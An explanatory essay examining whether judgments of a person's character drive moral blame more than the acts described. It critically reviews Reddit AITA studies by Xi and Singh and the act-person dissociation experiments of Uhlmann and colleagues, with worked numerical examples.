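# Do judgments of character drive moral blame more than the acts described?

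## What would it mean for character, not the act, to drive blame?

Blame is the judgment that somebody is at fault for something that happened, and it comes in degrees. Psychologists who study moral judgment have mostly asked which features of an act make people condemn it, such as the harm it did or the rule it broke. In *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier (2015) objected that this leaves out how badly people want to know what sort of person they are dealing with.

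Suppose Sam cooks a birthday dinner for six friends and asks them to come at seven. Nora, a considerate woman, arrives at half past eight without having called. The roast has dried out and Sam is close to tears. A second version of the story changes one word, calling Nora "rude" instead of "considerate". If readers blame her more in the second version, the extra blame comes from the word "rude" and whatever it leads them to suppose, because the story describes the same actions both times. The question is how large that extra blame is compared with the blame for the lateness itself.

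### Act, trait and three kinds of judgment

The act is what Nora did, with its circumstances and consequences, described without evaluating her: she came ninety minutes late without calling, and the dinner spoiled. A trait is a lasting disposition that someone ascribes to her, such as rudeness, immaturity or dishonesty. A trait attribution is a reader's conclusion that she has the trait, which the reader may get from the narrator or infer from the lateness.

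Blame here means holding someone at fault for something, to some degree, as when a reader blames Nora for the ruined dinner. A wrongness judgment is the view that an act is morally bad or forbidden, whoever did it. A character judgment is a view of how good or bad Nora is in general. In *Moral Judgments*, a review of the field, Malle (2021) separates character judgments from the other two because people infer character from an event, whereas blame and wrongness judgments assess the event itself.

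Small changes to the story show how judgments of wrongness, blame and character can differ. Suppose Nora fell asleep on the sofa after a long shift. Hardly anyone would call that morally wrong, because people reserve the phrase for things done on purpose. In a random sample of 100 uses of "morally wrong" from a large body of American English, Malle found only one that referred to arguably unintentional behaviour. Yet Sam's friends may still blame Nora, since she could and should have set an alarm. Or suppose she stayed at home on purpose to finish a television series, but Sam's oven broke down and dinner was late anyway. Her choice is no less wrong, but there is less to blame her for. In *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction after reviewing experiments, concluding that wrongness judgments depend mainly on what the person wanted and believed, while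 blame also depends on the outcome. Finally, suppose Nora arrives late, notices Sam's face and smiles with satisfaction. Her lateness and its effect on dinner haven't changed, but a reader may now think much less of her.

People do not always keep these distinctions when they answer on a rating scale. Malle cites experiments in which ratings of "wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy" were almost the same. So the wording of the question matters in every study of this kind, and a result about one of the three judgments may not hold for the others.

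The word "rude" is awkward because it can describe an act or a trait. "Turning up at half past eight without a call was rude" evaluates an act, while "Nora is rude" makes the far bigger claim that she has a trait. According to the encyclopedia entry *Trait Inference*, psychologists of the 1960s and 1970s expected a careful observer to want evidence, before calling a man rude, that he is rude to people in general, ruder than others are, and consistently rude over a long period. Researchers who sort stories by content have classified rudeness both ways. Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, list being rude to somebody as a type of conduct. Xi and Singh (2023), in *Moral Sparks in Social Media Narratives*, count "immature and rude" among the character traits that they report attract readers' attention and stimulate blame.

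People can infer a trait from a described act even when the description doesn't name the trait. In five studies reported in *The person reference process in spontaneous trait inferences*, Todorov and Uleman showed participants two faces together with a sentence about something one of the two people had done. The sentence implied a trait. Participants later saw a face with a trait word and had to say whether that word had been in the sentence. They wrongly remembered the implied trait more often when it came with the actor's face than when it came with a control face, even after a week's delay. They had evidently attached the trait to the actor without being asked to. But attaching a trait to someone falls well short of condemning them. Malle points out that nobody knows how often people spontaneously infer *moral* character, and that when experimenters ask for ratings of it, the answers tend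 to stay near the middle of the scale.

### Three claims in one

"Character drives blame" can mean at least three things: that traits affect blame more than acts do, that acts affect blame by changing how people judge traits, or that people who seem to be judging an act are judging the person who did it.

The weight claim is that blame moves further when the trait changes and the act stays the same than when the act changes and the trait stays the same. It fails if changing the act moves blame as much or more. The natural test is an experiment that pairs every act with every trait, so that their effects can be measured separately.

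The route claim is about how an act affects blame. Arriving ninety minutes late might raise blame because it ruined a dinner, or because readers infer from it that Nora is rude and they blame rude people. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to stop the lateness from changing readers' opinion of Nora. The experimenter could first settle that opinion with a long, consistent record of how she treats her friends, then vary how late she is. If blame then hardly changes, the lateness had been raising blame through the inferred trait. If blame rises as steeply as it does among readers who know nothing about her, the result counts against the route claim.

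An easier method is to ask each reader for a trait rating as well as a blame rating, then calculate how much of the act's effect on blame disappears once the trait ratings are accounted for. This is called a mediation analysis. It can make the route claim look plausible but cannot establish it, because a reader who has already decided to blame Nora may call her rude afterwards to match. Malle also raises a problem with experiments on character and blame generally, which is that learning about someone's character invites guesses about what she intended or what she owed to others. Any of those guesses might cause what appears in the analysis to be an effect of the trait.

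The object claim is that when people are asked whether an act was wrong, they instead answer whether the person is good or bad. This is the bold part of what Uhlmann and colleagues call the person-centred account, and they say only that people *often* seem to do this. Xi and Singh, citing them, omit the "often" and write that people making moral evaluations ask about the person and do not ask about the act.

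A question about blame is a poor way to test the object claim, because "how much blame does Nora deserve?" already names a person. It is better to ask how wrong it was to arrive ninety minutes late without calling. If people answer that by judging Nora instead, their answers should get harsher when she smiles at Sam's distress, although the smile has no bearing on how late she was. Ratings of the act and ratings of the person should also rise and fall together. If readers rate one act as worse but think a different act shows worse character, they must be answering two different questions. Uhlmann and colleagues report such cases as evidence that people care about character. They are good evidence of that, but they also show that people can keep the two questions separate when asked both, which limits the object claim.

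One of these claims can hold while another fails. Suppose the route claim is right, and lateness raises blame only by convincing readers that Nora is rude. Being ninety minutes late may convince them more than a single adjective from the narrator does. The act would then affect blame more than the trait word, and the weight claim would fail even though the whole effect depended on readers' judgments of character. The weight claim could also hold without the route claim, if the trait word affected blame more than the act did and the act's smaller effect came purely from the ruined dinner.

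### More than what?

The weight claim has a further difficulty that is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose an experimenter writes four versions of the story and asks readers how much blame Nora deserves, from 0 to 100. These averages are invented:

| | Nora is considerate | Nora is rude |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes late | 20 | 35 |
| Ninety minutes late | 50 | 65 |

The effect of the act is the bottom-row average minus the top-row average: (50 + 65)/2 − (20 + 35)/2 = 57.5 − 27.5 = 30 points. The effect of the trait is the right-column average minus the left-column average: (35 + 65)/2 − (20 + 50)/2 = 50 − 35 = 15 points. The act's effect is twice as large as the trait's, so the experimenter reports that the weight claim is false.

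A colleague runs the same experiment with two substitutions. Her worse act is thirty minutes late, and her worse trait is cruelty:

| | Nora is considerate | Nora is cruel |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes late | 20 | 50 |
| Thirty minutes late | 30 | 60 |

Now the act adds (30 + 60)/2 − (20 + 50)/2 = 10 points and the trait adds (50 + 60)/2 − (20 + 30)/2 = 30 points. The trait adds three times as much as the act, so the colleague reports that the weight claim is true.

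The two experimenters' results are compatible. The same readers could have produced both tables by adding 10 points of blame for thirty minutes, 30 for ninety, 15 for rudeness and 30 for cruelty. The results differ only because the experimenters chose different gaps between their acts and between their traits. Converting to standard units does not remove this difference, because dividing both effects in the second table by the same number leaves their ratio at three to one.

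An average can mislead even within one table. If the bottom right cell of the first table were 80 instead of 65, rudeness would add 15 points when Nora is ten minutes late and 30 when she is ninety minutes late. The trait's effect would then have no single value, because it would depend on how late she was.

The claim that character outweighs the act is still meaningful, but only for a specified range of acts and traits. An experimenter could sample acts and traits from a collection of real stories, in proportion to how often they occur, and the result would then hold for stories of that kind. Or separate groups of readers could first rate how bad each act is and how bad each trait is, so that the experiment compares differences of similar size. That is fairer, though ten points of badness in an act may not equal ten points in a person.

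### Stories that come with verdicts

The Reddit discussion board r/AmItheAsshole is a large source of real stories. Marc Beaulac started it in 2013 to get an outside opinion on an office quarrel over the thermostat, according to WHYY's *What's fueling the rise of AITA*. An author describes a conflict and asks whether they were in the wrong. Commenters reply with their reasons and a verdict code: YTA ("you're the asshole") if the author is at fault, NTA ("not the asshole") if the other side is, ESH ("everyone sucks here") if everyone is, NAH ("no assholes here") if nobody is, and INFO if they need more information to judge. After 18 hours, a bot labels the post with the verdict from the comment with the most votes. From November 2022 to April 2023, 72 percent of verdicts were NTA and 16 percent were YTA, according to the web page *amitheasshole flairs*. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly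 Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board had 2.8 million weekly visitors in August 2026.

The forum is useful to people who build models of moral judgment. The short scenarios that psychologists write for experiments are well controlled, but Chen and colleagues note that they lack the detail and competing obligations of a real quarrel. Forum posts have that detail and come with readers' judgments, so a program can learn to predict the verdict from the text. There are also many of them, and Yudkin and colleagues analysed 369,161 posts and 11 million comments. Researchers also use the verdicts to test models. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) uses the top comment as a stand-in for the truth and tests language models on 2,000 posts in which readers had found the poster at fault.

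It is less clear whether the forum's verdicts judge the act or the person, since "asshole" describes a person and wrongness belongs to an act. Yudkin and colleagues saw that this could be a problem, so they asked a representative sample of Americans to describe times when they had worried about being in the wrong, and had other people rate how wrong the writers were. Across 29 types of dilemma, those ratings correlated at 0.68 with the share of negative verdicts on the forum. This gives some support for reading the verdicts as judgments of wrongness, but each measure accounts for a little under half of the variation in the other, and the correlation compares averages for whole types of conflict, not two judgments of the same story. *What Reddit Can Teach Us About Moral Philosophy* (Harvey, 2020) describes a shared understanding on the forum that YTA ("you're the asshole") need not condemn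 anyone's whole character. Presumably some commenters mean it that way and others do not, but both uses are coded the same.

The range of acts is also narrow. The forum excludes conflicts involving physical violence, and Yudkin and colleagues describe everyday dilemmas as typically mild. The acts in the colleague's experiment with the thirty-minute delay were similarly close in severity, which is partly why the trait seemed to matter so much.

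The narrator is also a party to the quarrel. Harvey noticed that the other person in these stories often suddenly starts to shriek or throw a tantrum for no evident reason. "She threw a tantrum" describes something a woman did and also implies that she is immature.

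## What did the study of Reddit stories find, and can it separate traits from acts?

In *Moral Judgments in Narratives on Reddit*, Xi and Singh (2023) used phrases like "she threw a tantrum" to study character in thousands of forum posts. ACM (2025) published a later version as *Moral Sparks in Social Media Narratives*. Xi and Singh report that events suggesting a bad trait attract commenters' attention and are associated with blame. Because they looked up the traits from the events, their data cannot show whether the trait or the event itself is responsible.

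### From a quoted sentence to a trait

Commenters on the forum often copy a sentence from the post and reply to it. Xi and Singh call the copied sentence a "moral spark" and treat it as a sign of what caught the commenter's attention. In their example, a vegan narrator complains about an aunt who "feels compelled to force meat down my throat". A commenter quotes the sentence, sides with the narrator and calls the aunt's behaviour assault.

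The study began with 351,067 posts from June 2013 to November 2021 and about 10.3 million comments replying directly to them. After a stricter filter on the comments, 51,803 posts remained. Of these, 24,672 contained at least one sentence that a commenter had quoted, and 175,988 comments included such quotes. The posts contained 483,583 sentences, and commenters quoted about 20 percent of them.

A program then reduced each sentence to a subject, a verb and an object, roughly "aunt, force, meat". A second program matched the result to an entry in ATOMIC, a large collection of everyday knowledge that Sap, Le Bras and colleagues built for computers to use (*ATOMIC*, 2018). It holds 877,000 short descriptions of things that tend to go together, such as that someone who receives a compliment will probably return it. According to *Towards an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning*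 (2020), the knowledge was crowdsourced and covers 24,000 short events. Researchers call such a collection a commonsense graph because it links each event to other items by labelled connections.

Xi and Singh used only one of the nine kinds of connection in a 2021 extension of ATOMIC, which records how the subject of an event "is seen". For example, the entry "PersonX forces people" is linked to "controlling", "aggressive", "obsessive" and "powerful". To find the right entry for a sentence, the program collected entries that shared a word with the sentence, narrowed them to 30 by comparing their wording, and ranked those by similarity of meaning. The program therefore labelled the aunt "controlling" whether or not anyone who had read the post thought she was.

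The researchers had three colleagues check the matching on 150 randomly chosen sentences, rating from 1 to 5 how closely the event described what happened. The paper reports the average as 4.56 in one place and 4.16 in another. The most generous rater averaged 4.56 and the strictest 3.92, so 4.56 cannot be the average of all three, and 4.16 is probably right. The raters agreed moderately with one another (a correlation of 0.51). The check is decent support for the matching of events, but it covered only events, so it doesn't show whether "controlling" was a fair description of the aunt.

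### What commenters quoted and whom they blamed

To find out which events attract quotation, Xi and Singh used logistic regression, a standard method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to other variables. They fitted a separate equation for each event:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β·X + Σ αᵢDᵢ

Here p is the probability that a commenter quotes the sentence, and X is 1 if the sentence contains the event and 0 if it doesn't. The D terms indicate the event's broad domain, such as food, money or romance. The odds of quotation are p / (1 − p), and e^β is the odds ratio, the number by which the event multiplies those odds.

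Among thirty frequent events, those linked to more quotation had odds ratios between 1.42 and 3.33. Commenters quoted about 20 percent of sentences, so the ordinary odds of quotation were 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Ignoring differences between domains, an odds ratio of 1.42 raises those odds to 0.36, a probability of about 26 percent, and an odds ratio of 3.33 raises them to 0.83, a probability of about 45 percent. So the strongest of these events roughly doubled a sentence's chance of being quoted.

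Threatening someone's existence, which ATOMIC links to "reactive", "immature" and "frightening", was one of the events that made quotation more likely. Deciding to go to college, which it links to "achiever", "young" and "decisive", made quotation less likely.

For blame, the researchers analyzed only quoted sentences in comments with a YTA or NTA verdict. They used a program to identify the verdicts, and a check of 500 of its readings found 5 percent false positives and 6 percent false negatives. They then converted each verdict about the narrator into a verdict about the subject of the quoted sentence. In one version of the paper, the stated rule is to mark the subject as blameless if the subject is "I" and the verdict is NTA, and as blameworthy otherwise. Taken literally, that rule would mark the aunt as blameworthy even in a comment that blamed the narrator, so the researchers presumably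 didn't apply it exactly as written.

Finally, they calculated how strongly the presence of each event correlated with blame for its subject. Being mean to someone and being unable to help someone both correlated with more blame, and so did "PersonX would be late", which is what Nora did to Sam. Events linked to "responsible" or "determined" correlated with less blame.

Sympathy was an exception. Commenters were more likely to quote a sentence in which someone gets bullied, an event linked to "sad", but they blamed that person less. Xi and Singh attribute this to sympathy, which reduced blame in earlier psychological work. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that someone who gets bullied hasn't done anything in that sentence to be blamed for. "Sad" also isn't much of a character trait, since it describes how a person feels at the time.

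Sympathy also affects attention less consistently than it affects blame. A cancer diagnosis, which ATOMIC links to "ill" and "doomed", made quotation less likely, whereas bullying made it more likely. In the abstract of the published version, Xi and Singh report only that sympathetic traits such as "vulnerable" reduce attention. They also report there that giving language models the quoted sentences improved their predictions of verdicts by up to 5.5 percent on a standard accuracy measure. One would expect that improvement whether readers were reacting to acts or to people.

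It is also unclear whether attention comes before blame. A commenter who has already decided that the narrator is at fault may well search the post for a damning sentence to quote, which would produce the same correlation.

### Why the data cannot credit the trait

Suppose that the data contained only three events, with these invented results:

| Event in the quoted sentence | Trait listed for the event | Subjects blamed |
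|---|---|---|
| Arrives late | Rude | 60% |
| Starts screaming | Rude | 70% |
| Brings a dish | Generous | 20% |

Three different accounts reproduce the table exactly. In the first, only acts matter, so arriving late produces 60 points of blame, screaming 70 and bringing a dish 20, and rudeness adds nothing. In the second, the acts alone produce 20, 30 and 20 points, and rudeness adds 40 to each of the first two. In the third, which gives character the most weight, the acts alone produce 5, 15 and 20 points, and rudeness adds 55 to each of the first two.

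The same thing happens with any number of events. We can write the blame for event e as A(e) + b·T(e), where A(e) is the contribution of the act, b is the contribution of rudeness, and T(e) is 1 if the event's list includes "rude" and 0 otherwise. Replacing b with any other number c, and A(e) with A(e) + (b − c)·T(e), leaves the total for every event unchanged. Every value of b therefore fits the data equally well.

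ATOMIC assigns traits to the event without information about the person in the story, so it labels every late arrival "rude." The act and the trait are therefore completely confounded, meaning that they vary together and their effects cannot be separated. Ten million more posts would make the percentages more precise but would not solve this problem. To choose between the accounts, the analysts need to compare late arrivals by people whom readers see as rude with late arrivals by people whom they see as considerate.

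In data with equal numbers of each event, a statistical model that predicted blame from the trait alone would still estimate that rudeness adds 45 points (the average of 60 and 70, minus 20). But those 45 points are just the difference in blame between arriving late or screaming and bringing a dish, so they don't show an effect of character.

The X in Xi and Singh's equation is always an event or a feature of the language. They used traits afterwards, to describe the events that scored high or low. They therefore have no estimate of a trait's effect to compare with the effect of an act.

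The study did not separately measure how bad each act was, so commenters may be reacting more to a threat than to a decision to go to college because threatening someone is much worse. The domain terms in the equation don't control for this, since the domain called "emotion-fueled moments" contains both starting to scream and forgetting to study. If raters had scored the acts from neutral descriptions, the researchers could have compared equally bad events that suggest different traits. Those ratings would need to capture everything about the act that matters for blame, which is difficult, but the comparison would at least rule out the most obvious alternative explanation.

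Some of the event descriptions, such as "PersonX is mean to PersonY," already evaluate what the person did. If people blame someone for conduct described as mean, it is hard to know what their blame shows about the role of character.

"PersonX would be late" is a better case, since lateness can be described without evaluating anybody, but the matching leaves out most of the details a reader would use. Someone who arrives ten minutes late because of an accident and someone who arrives ninety minutes late after finishing a television series can both match this entry and so receive the same traits. A reader of both stories would probably draw very different conclusions about the two people. ATOMIC records what contributors associated with a short phrase, which is a poor substitute for the traits someone would attribute after reading the whole story.

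Xi and Singh do not claim that traits count for more than acts. They report associations between events, quotation and blame, though phrases such as "stimulate blame" suggest more. When explaining why their research matters, they do say that people judge the person instead of the act, omitting Uhlmann and colleagues' qualifier "often". But they present this as already known from psychology, and nothing in the forum data tests it.

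### How narrators describe people

*The Blame Game* (Xi and Singh, 2023), an earlier study by the same researchers, examined the wording of posts more directly. It covered 32,696 posts from July 2020 to July 2021 with a verdict of YTA or NTA. Each post had at least 50 direct comments, and most commenters agreed with the final verdict. A program separated the narrator from the other people in the story and collected the verbs and adjectives used with each. The researchers then scored these words using published word lists. The subject of "attack", for example, has high agency, meaning the word presents them as actively making decisions, whereas the subject of "need" has low agency.

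These are some of the odds ratios for the narrator being blamed. A number above 1 means that blame was more likely:

| Feature of the post | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Narrator appears as the one acting | 1.93 |
| Narrator appears as the one acted upon | 0.53 |
| High-agency verbs for the narrator | 2.00 |
| Sadness words for the narrator | 0.31 |
| Fear words for the narrator | 2.33 |
| Disgust words for other people | 2.16 |
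| Negative tone overall | 3.18 |

Much of this evidence concerns acts. Narrators who do things to other people attract more blame than those who have things done to them. Narrators who described the other side in disgusted terms were also more likely to be blamed. Perhaps readers took the language as evidence about the narrator's character, or perhaps people who have behaved badly are more inclined to insult their opponents. It is impossible to tell from the study which explanation is right.

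The sizes of the odds ratios also need careful interpretation. Xi and Singh divided the number of words from each list by the number of descriptions of the person. If those scores went straight into the regression, the odds ratio of 0.31 for sadness words compares a narrator with no such words to one with a sadness word for every description, and few real posts can differ by that much. One unit of "narrator appears as the one acting" is a different quantity, so the odds ratios in the table can't be used to rank the features by importance.

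*The Blame Game* also includes something like a comparison between descriptions of people and the content of the story. Using all their features, Xi and Singh predicted verdicts with a score of 0.65, where random guessing scored 0.50 and perfect prediction would score 1. The score fell to 0.49 when they removed the features covering how posts described the people involved, and to 0.53 when they instead removed those covering topics and common words. Someone looking for evidence that character outweighs conduct might cite the larger drop for descriptions of people.

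The study of Reddit stories can't separate traits from acts, because its features describing people include scores for verbs, and verbs report what people did. In one of the paper's examples, "Alice betrayed Bob", the word list gives Alice a negative score as the person betraying. That score mixes her act with the narrator's opinion of her, so removing such features removes information about both acts and character.

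The adjectives might have measured traits more cleanly, since "selfish" can describe someone without saying what they did. But Xi and Singh combined adjectives and verbs into one score for several of their features, and they do not report what the adjectives contributed alone. The program also did not account for who gave each description. In their example, "she calls me a terrible aunt", it attached "terrible" to the narrator, although this was someone else's accusation. A reader might reject that accusation and think worse of the accuser.

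Other researchers have looked at grammar and tone. Xi and Singh cite Zhou, Smith and Lee (2021) as evidence that the passive voice matters to how forum readers assign blame. But forum narrators choose their own grammar, and those who know they were at fault may choose it differently. Experimenters avoid this problem by varying the grammar themselves. *The Impact of the #MeToo Movement on Language at Court* (2022) describes one such experiment by Niemi and Young, who had people read fictional reports of rape. In about three-quarters of the sentences, either the victim or the perpetrator was the grammatical subject. Readers were more likely to shift some of the responsibility to the victim when the victim was the subject.

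So wording can influence judgments of responsibility even when the events are the same and no trait words are used. This makes it harder to find the effect of character in forum posts, because a post may make someone look worse by naming a trait or by the choice of who is the subject of each sentence.

The evidence on tone is less consistent. Xi and Singh report that Giorgi and colleagues (2023) found that a positive tone reduces blame. In *The Blame Game*, however, a positive tone was associated with slightly more blame for the narrator (an odds ratio of 1.18). A higher score on a scale from negative to positive was also associated with more blame (1.78), and a negative tone with much more. The researchers suggest that extreme feeling in either direction might attract blame. This is possible, but it is an after-the-fact explanation and is hard to reconcile with the finding by Giorgi and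 colleagues.

### Who is telling the story and who is judging it

Although gender and age are not character traits, narrators often state them, so researchers don't need to infer them from the act. Men and women can also do the same thing, which makes it easier to separate the person from the act than it is with rudeness. Still, the results have been unclear.

In *The Blame Game*, Xi and Singh found that men were more likely to be blamed, whether they were telling the story or appearing in someone else's. The association was small, at 0.17, where they counted anything above 0.35 as strong. When they grouped posts with similar titles into 47 clusters, only six showed a strong association between gender and blame. They also found small associations between blame and the narrator's age, and called the analysis "more suggestive than conclusive".

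They also cite De Candia and colleagues (2022) as finding that young and male narrators are more likely to receive negative judgments. But *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (2024) summarises earlier studies of Reddit as finding worse judgments for male and *older* protagonists. The earlier findings seem consistent about men but not about age.

The 2024 paper challenges the finding about men. If men and women tend to post about different quarrels, men might be blamed more often because of what they did, even if readers don't care about gender. The paper therefore uses an observational study designed to isolate the effect of the gender stated in a story. As its title states, it found an average effect of zero. This still leaves some room for bias, because readers could be harsher on men in some situations and harsher on women in others. The paper discusses a hypothesis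 under which the effects would cancel out in this way.

A difference that looked like a reaction to the kind of person involved may have been a difference in the situations. Similarly, the events Xi and Singh linked to "rude" could be judged differently from those linked to "generous" because the situations differ. Because the traits were looked up from the events, there is no way to run the equivalent check.

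The more recent *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2026) compares the people judging instead. It examines 126,716 comments on 36,163 posts in which narrators stated their gender and age. The commenters' gender and age came from their own posts. Commenters who shared the narrator's gender were 3.18 percentage points more likely to decide that the narrator was not to blame. Commenters closer to the narrator's age were also more lenient. For a 24-year-old narrator, a 36-year-old commenter was about one percentage point more likely to be lenient than a 54-year-old.

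The effect of gender rose to 5.4 points when the commenter shared the narrator's gender but not that of the other person in the quarrel, as one would expect if commenters were to some extent taking sides.

The statistical model accounted for some posts attracting more blame than others regardless of who reads them, so the result is not simply due to women telling more sympathetic stories. Some of the effect could come from people choosing which posts to comment on. Still, the result is decent evidence that something besides the act affects verdicts. The shift of three points is modest compared with the roughly 70 percent of comments that cleared the narrator.

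This result is not evidence about traits, because a commenter of the same gender might think the narrator a nicer person or might find it easier to imagine why she did what she did. Such commenters were also more likely to express an emotional reaction (by 2.38 points) and to show that they understood the narrator's experience (by 1.66 points), according to language models that scored the comments. Neither measure records what sort of person they thought the narrator was.

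None of these studies measured readers' trait attributions separately from the events in the story. The comments are the most promising place to look for these attributions, because readers sometimes call somebody selfish or childish outright. In *Morality in the Mundane*, Xi and Singh (2024) analysed the reasons commenters gave and reported that moral responses depended on the narrator's gender and the topic of the post. For example, the 2023 preprint reports that women attracted more judgments expressing anger and egoism in stories about work. However, the study did not compare the influence of traits with that of acts.

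A better study of the forum could record the traits that commenters ascribe to each person and have other people rate the acts from summaries with the trait words removed. It could then compare stories that describe similar acts but led commenters to different conclusions about character. This would still not show whether commenters settled on the trait or the verdict first. To find that out, an experimenter has to establish readers' opinion of the person before describing the act.

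## Do people judge the act and the person by different standards?

Researchers can't use forum posts to separate what somebody did from what readers thought that person was like. Experimenters have tried to separate the two by looking for pairs of acts where people condemn one act more but think worse of the person who did the other. The psychologist Eric Uhlmann and his collaborators designed many of these experiments to test the person-centred account of moral judgment.

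### Why a small act can count for a lot

Uhlmann and colleagues argue that people need to know whom to trust, so they look above all for integrity and empathy in others. Someone without integrity will abandon a joint project when it suits them, and someone without empathy has less to stop them from hurting people.

People can't observe these traits directly, so they infer them from behaviour. An act is soon over, but the trait behind it can lead to more acts of the same kind. Uhlmann and colleagues trace this idea to the philosopher David Hume, who held that a person is responsible for an action only if it came from something lasting in their character.

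Acts differ in how much they reveal. Suppose Sam thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Nora is callous, and that callous friends arrive late without calling 40 percent of the time while other friends do so 20 percent of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, then gives the chance that she is callous once she has arrived late:

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.22 ≈ 18 percent

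Now suppose that 20 percent of callous friends would smile at his distress, but only 1 percent of other friends would. If Sam had only the smile to go on, the chance would be:

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.02 / 0.029 ≈ 69 percent

Sam learns far more about Nora from the smile, which did no harm, than from the lateness that spoiled his dinner. These percentages are invented, but they show why a less harmful act can reveal more about a person.

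According to Uhlmann and colleagues, an act seems informative about character when it is rare or extreme, requires a sacrifice, or is decided on quickly. Breaking a strong social norm is also revealing because most people feel pressure to comply. Acts with several plausible motives are less informative, which is one reason a donation to charity reveals less about someone than a theft does. In *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, Pizarro, Tannenbaum and Uhlmann (2012) imagine a student who tells everyone he spends Friday nights at parties when he is taking food to the homeless. Because he keeps it secret, he can't be doing it to impress them.

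On this account, therefore, features of an act that reveal character can matter more than the harm it did or the rule it broke. In a hiring experiment in *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms* (Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier, 2011), for example, 81 adults compared two candidates for chief executive. One wanted a salary of $2 million. The other wanted $1 million and a signing bonus worth $40,000, which was either cash, a marble table or a marble table engraved with his portrait. On average, people favoured the cheaper candidate when he wanted cash, but when he wanted either table they favoured the other candidate, who would cost almost a million dollars more. On a scale from −3 to 3, where positive numbers favoured the cheaper candidate, preferences averaged 0.83 for the cash, −0.54 for the plain table and −1.04 for the table with the portrait.

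Participants also rated the request for a table as more revealing about the candidate than the request for a high salary. Differences in these ratings accounted for only about a fifth of the request's effect on how they evaluated him.

Employers have good reason to care about character when hiring, because what a new executive does next will affect them. Blaming someone for a past act is a different task. The premises explain why people would want to learn about character from an act, but it would take separate evidence to show that people use what they learn to decide how wrong the act was.

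The account may also conflict less with harm-based explanations of blame than it seems to. Pizarro and his co-authors suggest that people may condemn harmless acts because they expect the person to do real damage later, but they leave open whether this expectation is the main cause. If it is, people still care about harm, but they consider future harm as well as what has already happened.

### A worse act by a better person

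In *When Actions Speak Volumes*, Uhlmann, Zhu and Diermeier asked 82 American adults to read about two factory managers, each unhappy with a coworker. One punched the coworker in the face, and the other muttered a racial slur to himself. The researchers asked 39 participants whose act was more immoral and the other 43 who had the worse moral character. Both groups answered on a scale from 1 (the man who used the slur) to 7 (the man who threw the punch).

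The average rating was 5.64 for the act and 3.42 for character, so participants thought the punch was the worse act but the man who muttered the slur was the worse person. The result for character is weaker. It is 0.58 from the midpoint, compared with 1.64 for the act, and was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

Tannenbaum and colleagues found a similar reversal with two men who had each learned that his girlfriend was unfaithful. One beat up his girlfriend and the other beat up his girlfriend's cat. In their first study, 68 students compared the men on a 7-point scale, with higher numbers for the man who beat the cat. On average, they judged beating the girlfriend to be the more immoral act (3.04) but thought the man who beat the cat had the worse character (4.47).

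A second study, with 273 adults, removed the direct comparison. Each participant judged one man, and rated either his act or his character from 0 to 100:

| | Beat up his girlfriend | Beat up her cat |
|---|---|---|
| How bad was the act? | 80 | 73 |
| How bad is the man's character? | 51 | 61 |

The rarity of beating a cat does not seem to explain why the students judged the cat-beater more harshly. They did rate it as the less common act, but how rare they thought it was had no reliable relationship with how they judged either the act or the man. This fits the arithmetic above, in which rarity matters only if the act is much rarer among people without the trait.

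However, the questions about character were narrow. Participants in the second study judged how sadistic and cruel the man was, and how likely he was to have normal human feelings. These questions concern a lack of empathy, which cruelty to animals plausibly suggests. Someone could think the cat-beater was more sadistic and still think the man who beat his girlfriend was the worse person overall.

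Uhlmann and Zhu, in *Acts, Persons, and Intuitions*, used more unusual acts and asked directly about moral character. In one study, 91 adults compared a man who stole a dead chicken from a supermarket with a man who bought one and had sex with it before cooking and eating it. On average, they rated the theft as the more immoral act (3.29) but the second man as having the worse character (5.10), on a 7-point scale where higher numbers meant the second man. The reversal appeared again among 100 other adults who each judged one man on one question.

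Their two studies of a man who eats a dog killed by a truck are less clear. In the first, participants judged his character worse than that of a man who kept some dried beef that had fallen off a delivery truck, but the two acts got similar ratings. In the second, the comparison was with a man who stole a steak:

| | Stole a steak | Ate the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Is the behaviour morally wrong? | 6.11 | 3.61 |
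| Does he have poor moral character? | 5.63 | 5.00 |

Uhlmann and Zhu count this as an act-person dissociation because ratings of the men differ much less than ratings of their acts. The result suggests that people use different standards for acts and persons. But the thief has the higher average on both questions, so the less wrong act did not go with the worse character.

People can also approve of an act but think less of the person who did it. Uhlmann and colleagues describe a study in which participants thought it morally right to throw an injured man off a sinking lifeboat to save the other passengers, but thought less of passengers who did it, suspecting them of wanting to save themselves. In another study, participants judged a hospital administrator who bought equipment that would save many future patients instead of paying for one boy's operation. They praised the decision and rated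 him a better leader than an administrator who saved the boy, but they thought he had poor moral character, apparently because he seemed to lack empathy.

### What the reversals show about blame

These reversals count against the idea that people who seem to be judging an act are really judging the person. In the study of the slur and the punch, participants asked about the act had no chance to comment on either man's character. Anyone who wanted to condemn the bigot could only do so by calling his act worse, yet on average participants still judged the punch to be the worse act.

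Uhlmann and colleagues report a study by Gromet, Goodwin and Darley that resembles the case of Nora's smile. Signs that a killer had enjoyed the killing, such as cutting up the body, made participants think worse of him but did not make them judge the killing more wrong. Wrongness ratings for murder may already be so high that they had little room to rise, so a milder act would be a more convincing test. The signs of pleasure also made participants more likely to recommend the death penalty, which suggests that people's view of a person can affect the punishment they favor even when it doesn't affect how wrong they judge the act.

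Across the studies, people's ratings of acts mostly followed the harm done. The punch hurt the coworker, while nobody heard the slur. Ratings of character followed what the act suggested about the man, such as contempt for Black people or pleasure in cruelty. Uhlmann and Zhu predicted this pattern, but the researchers did not vary harm and character separately. The acts in each pair also differ in other ways. For example, punching someone and stealing a chicken are crimes, but muttering a slur to oneself is not, and participants may have had the law in mind.

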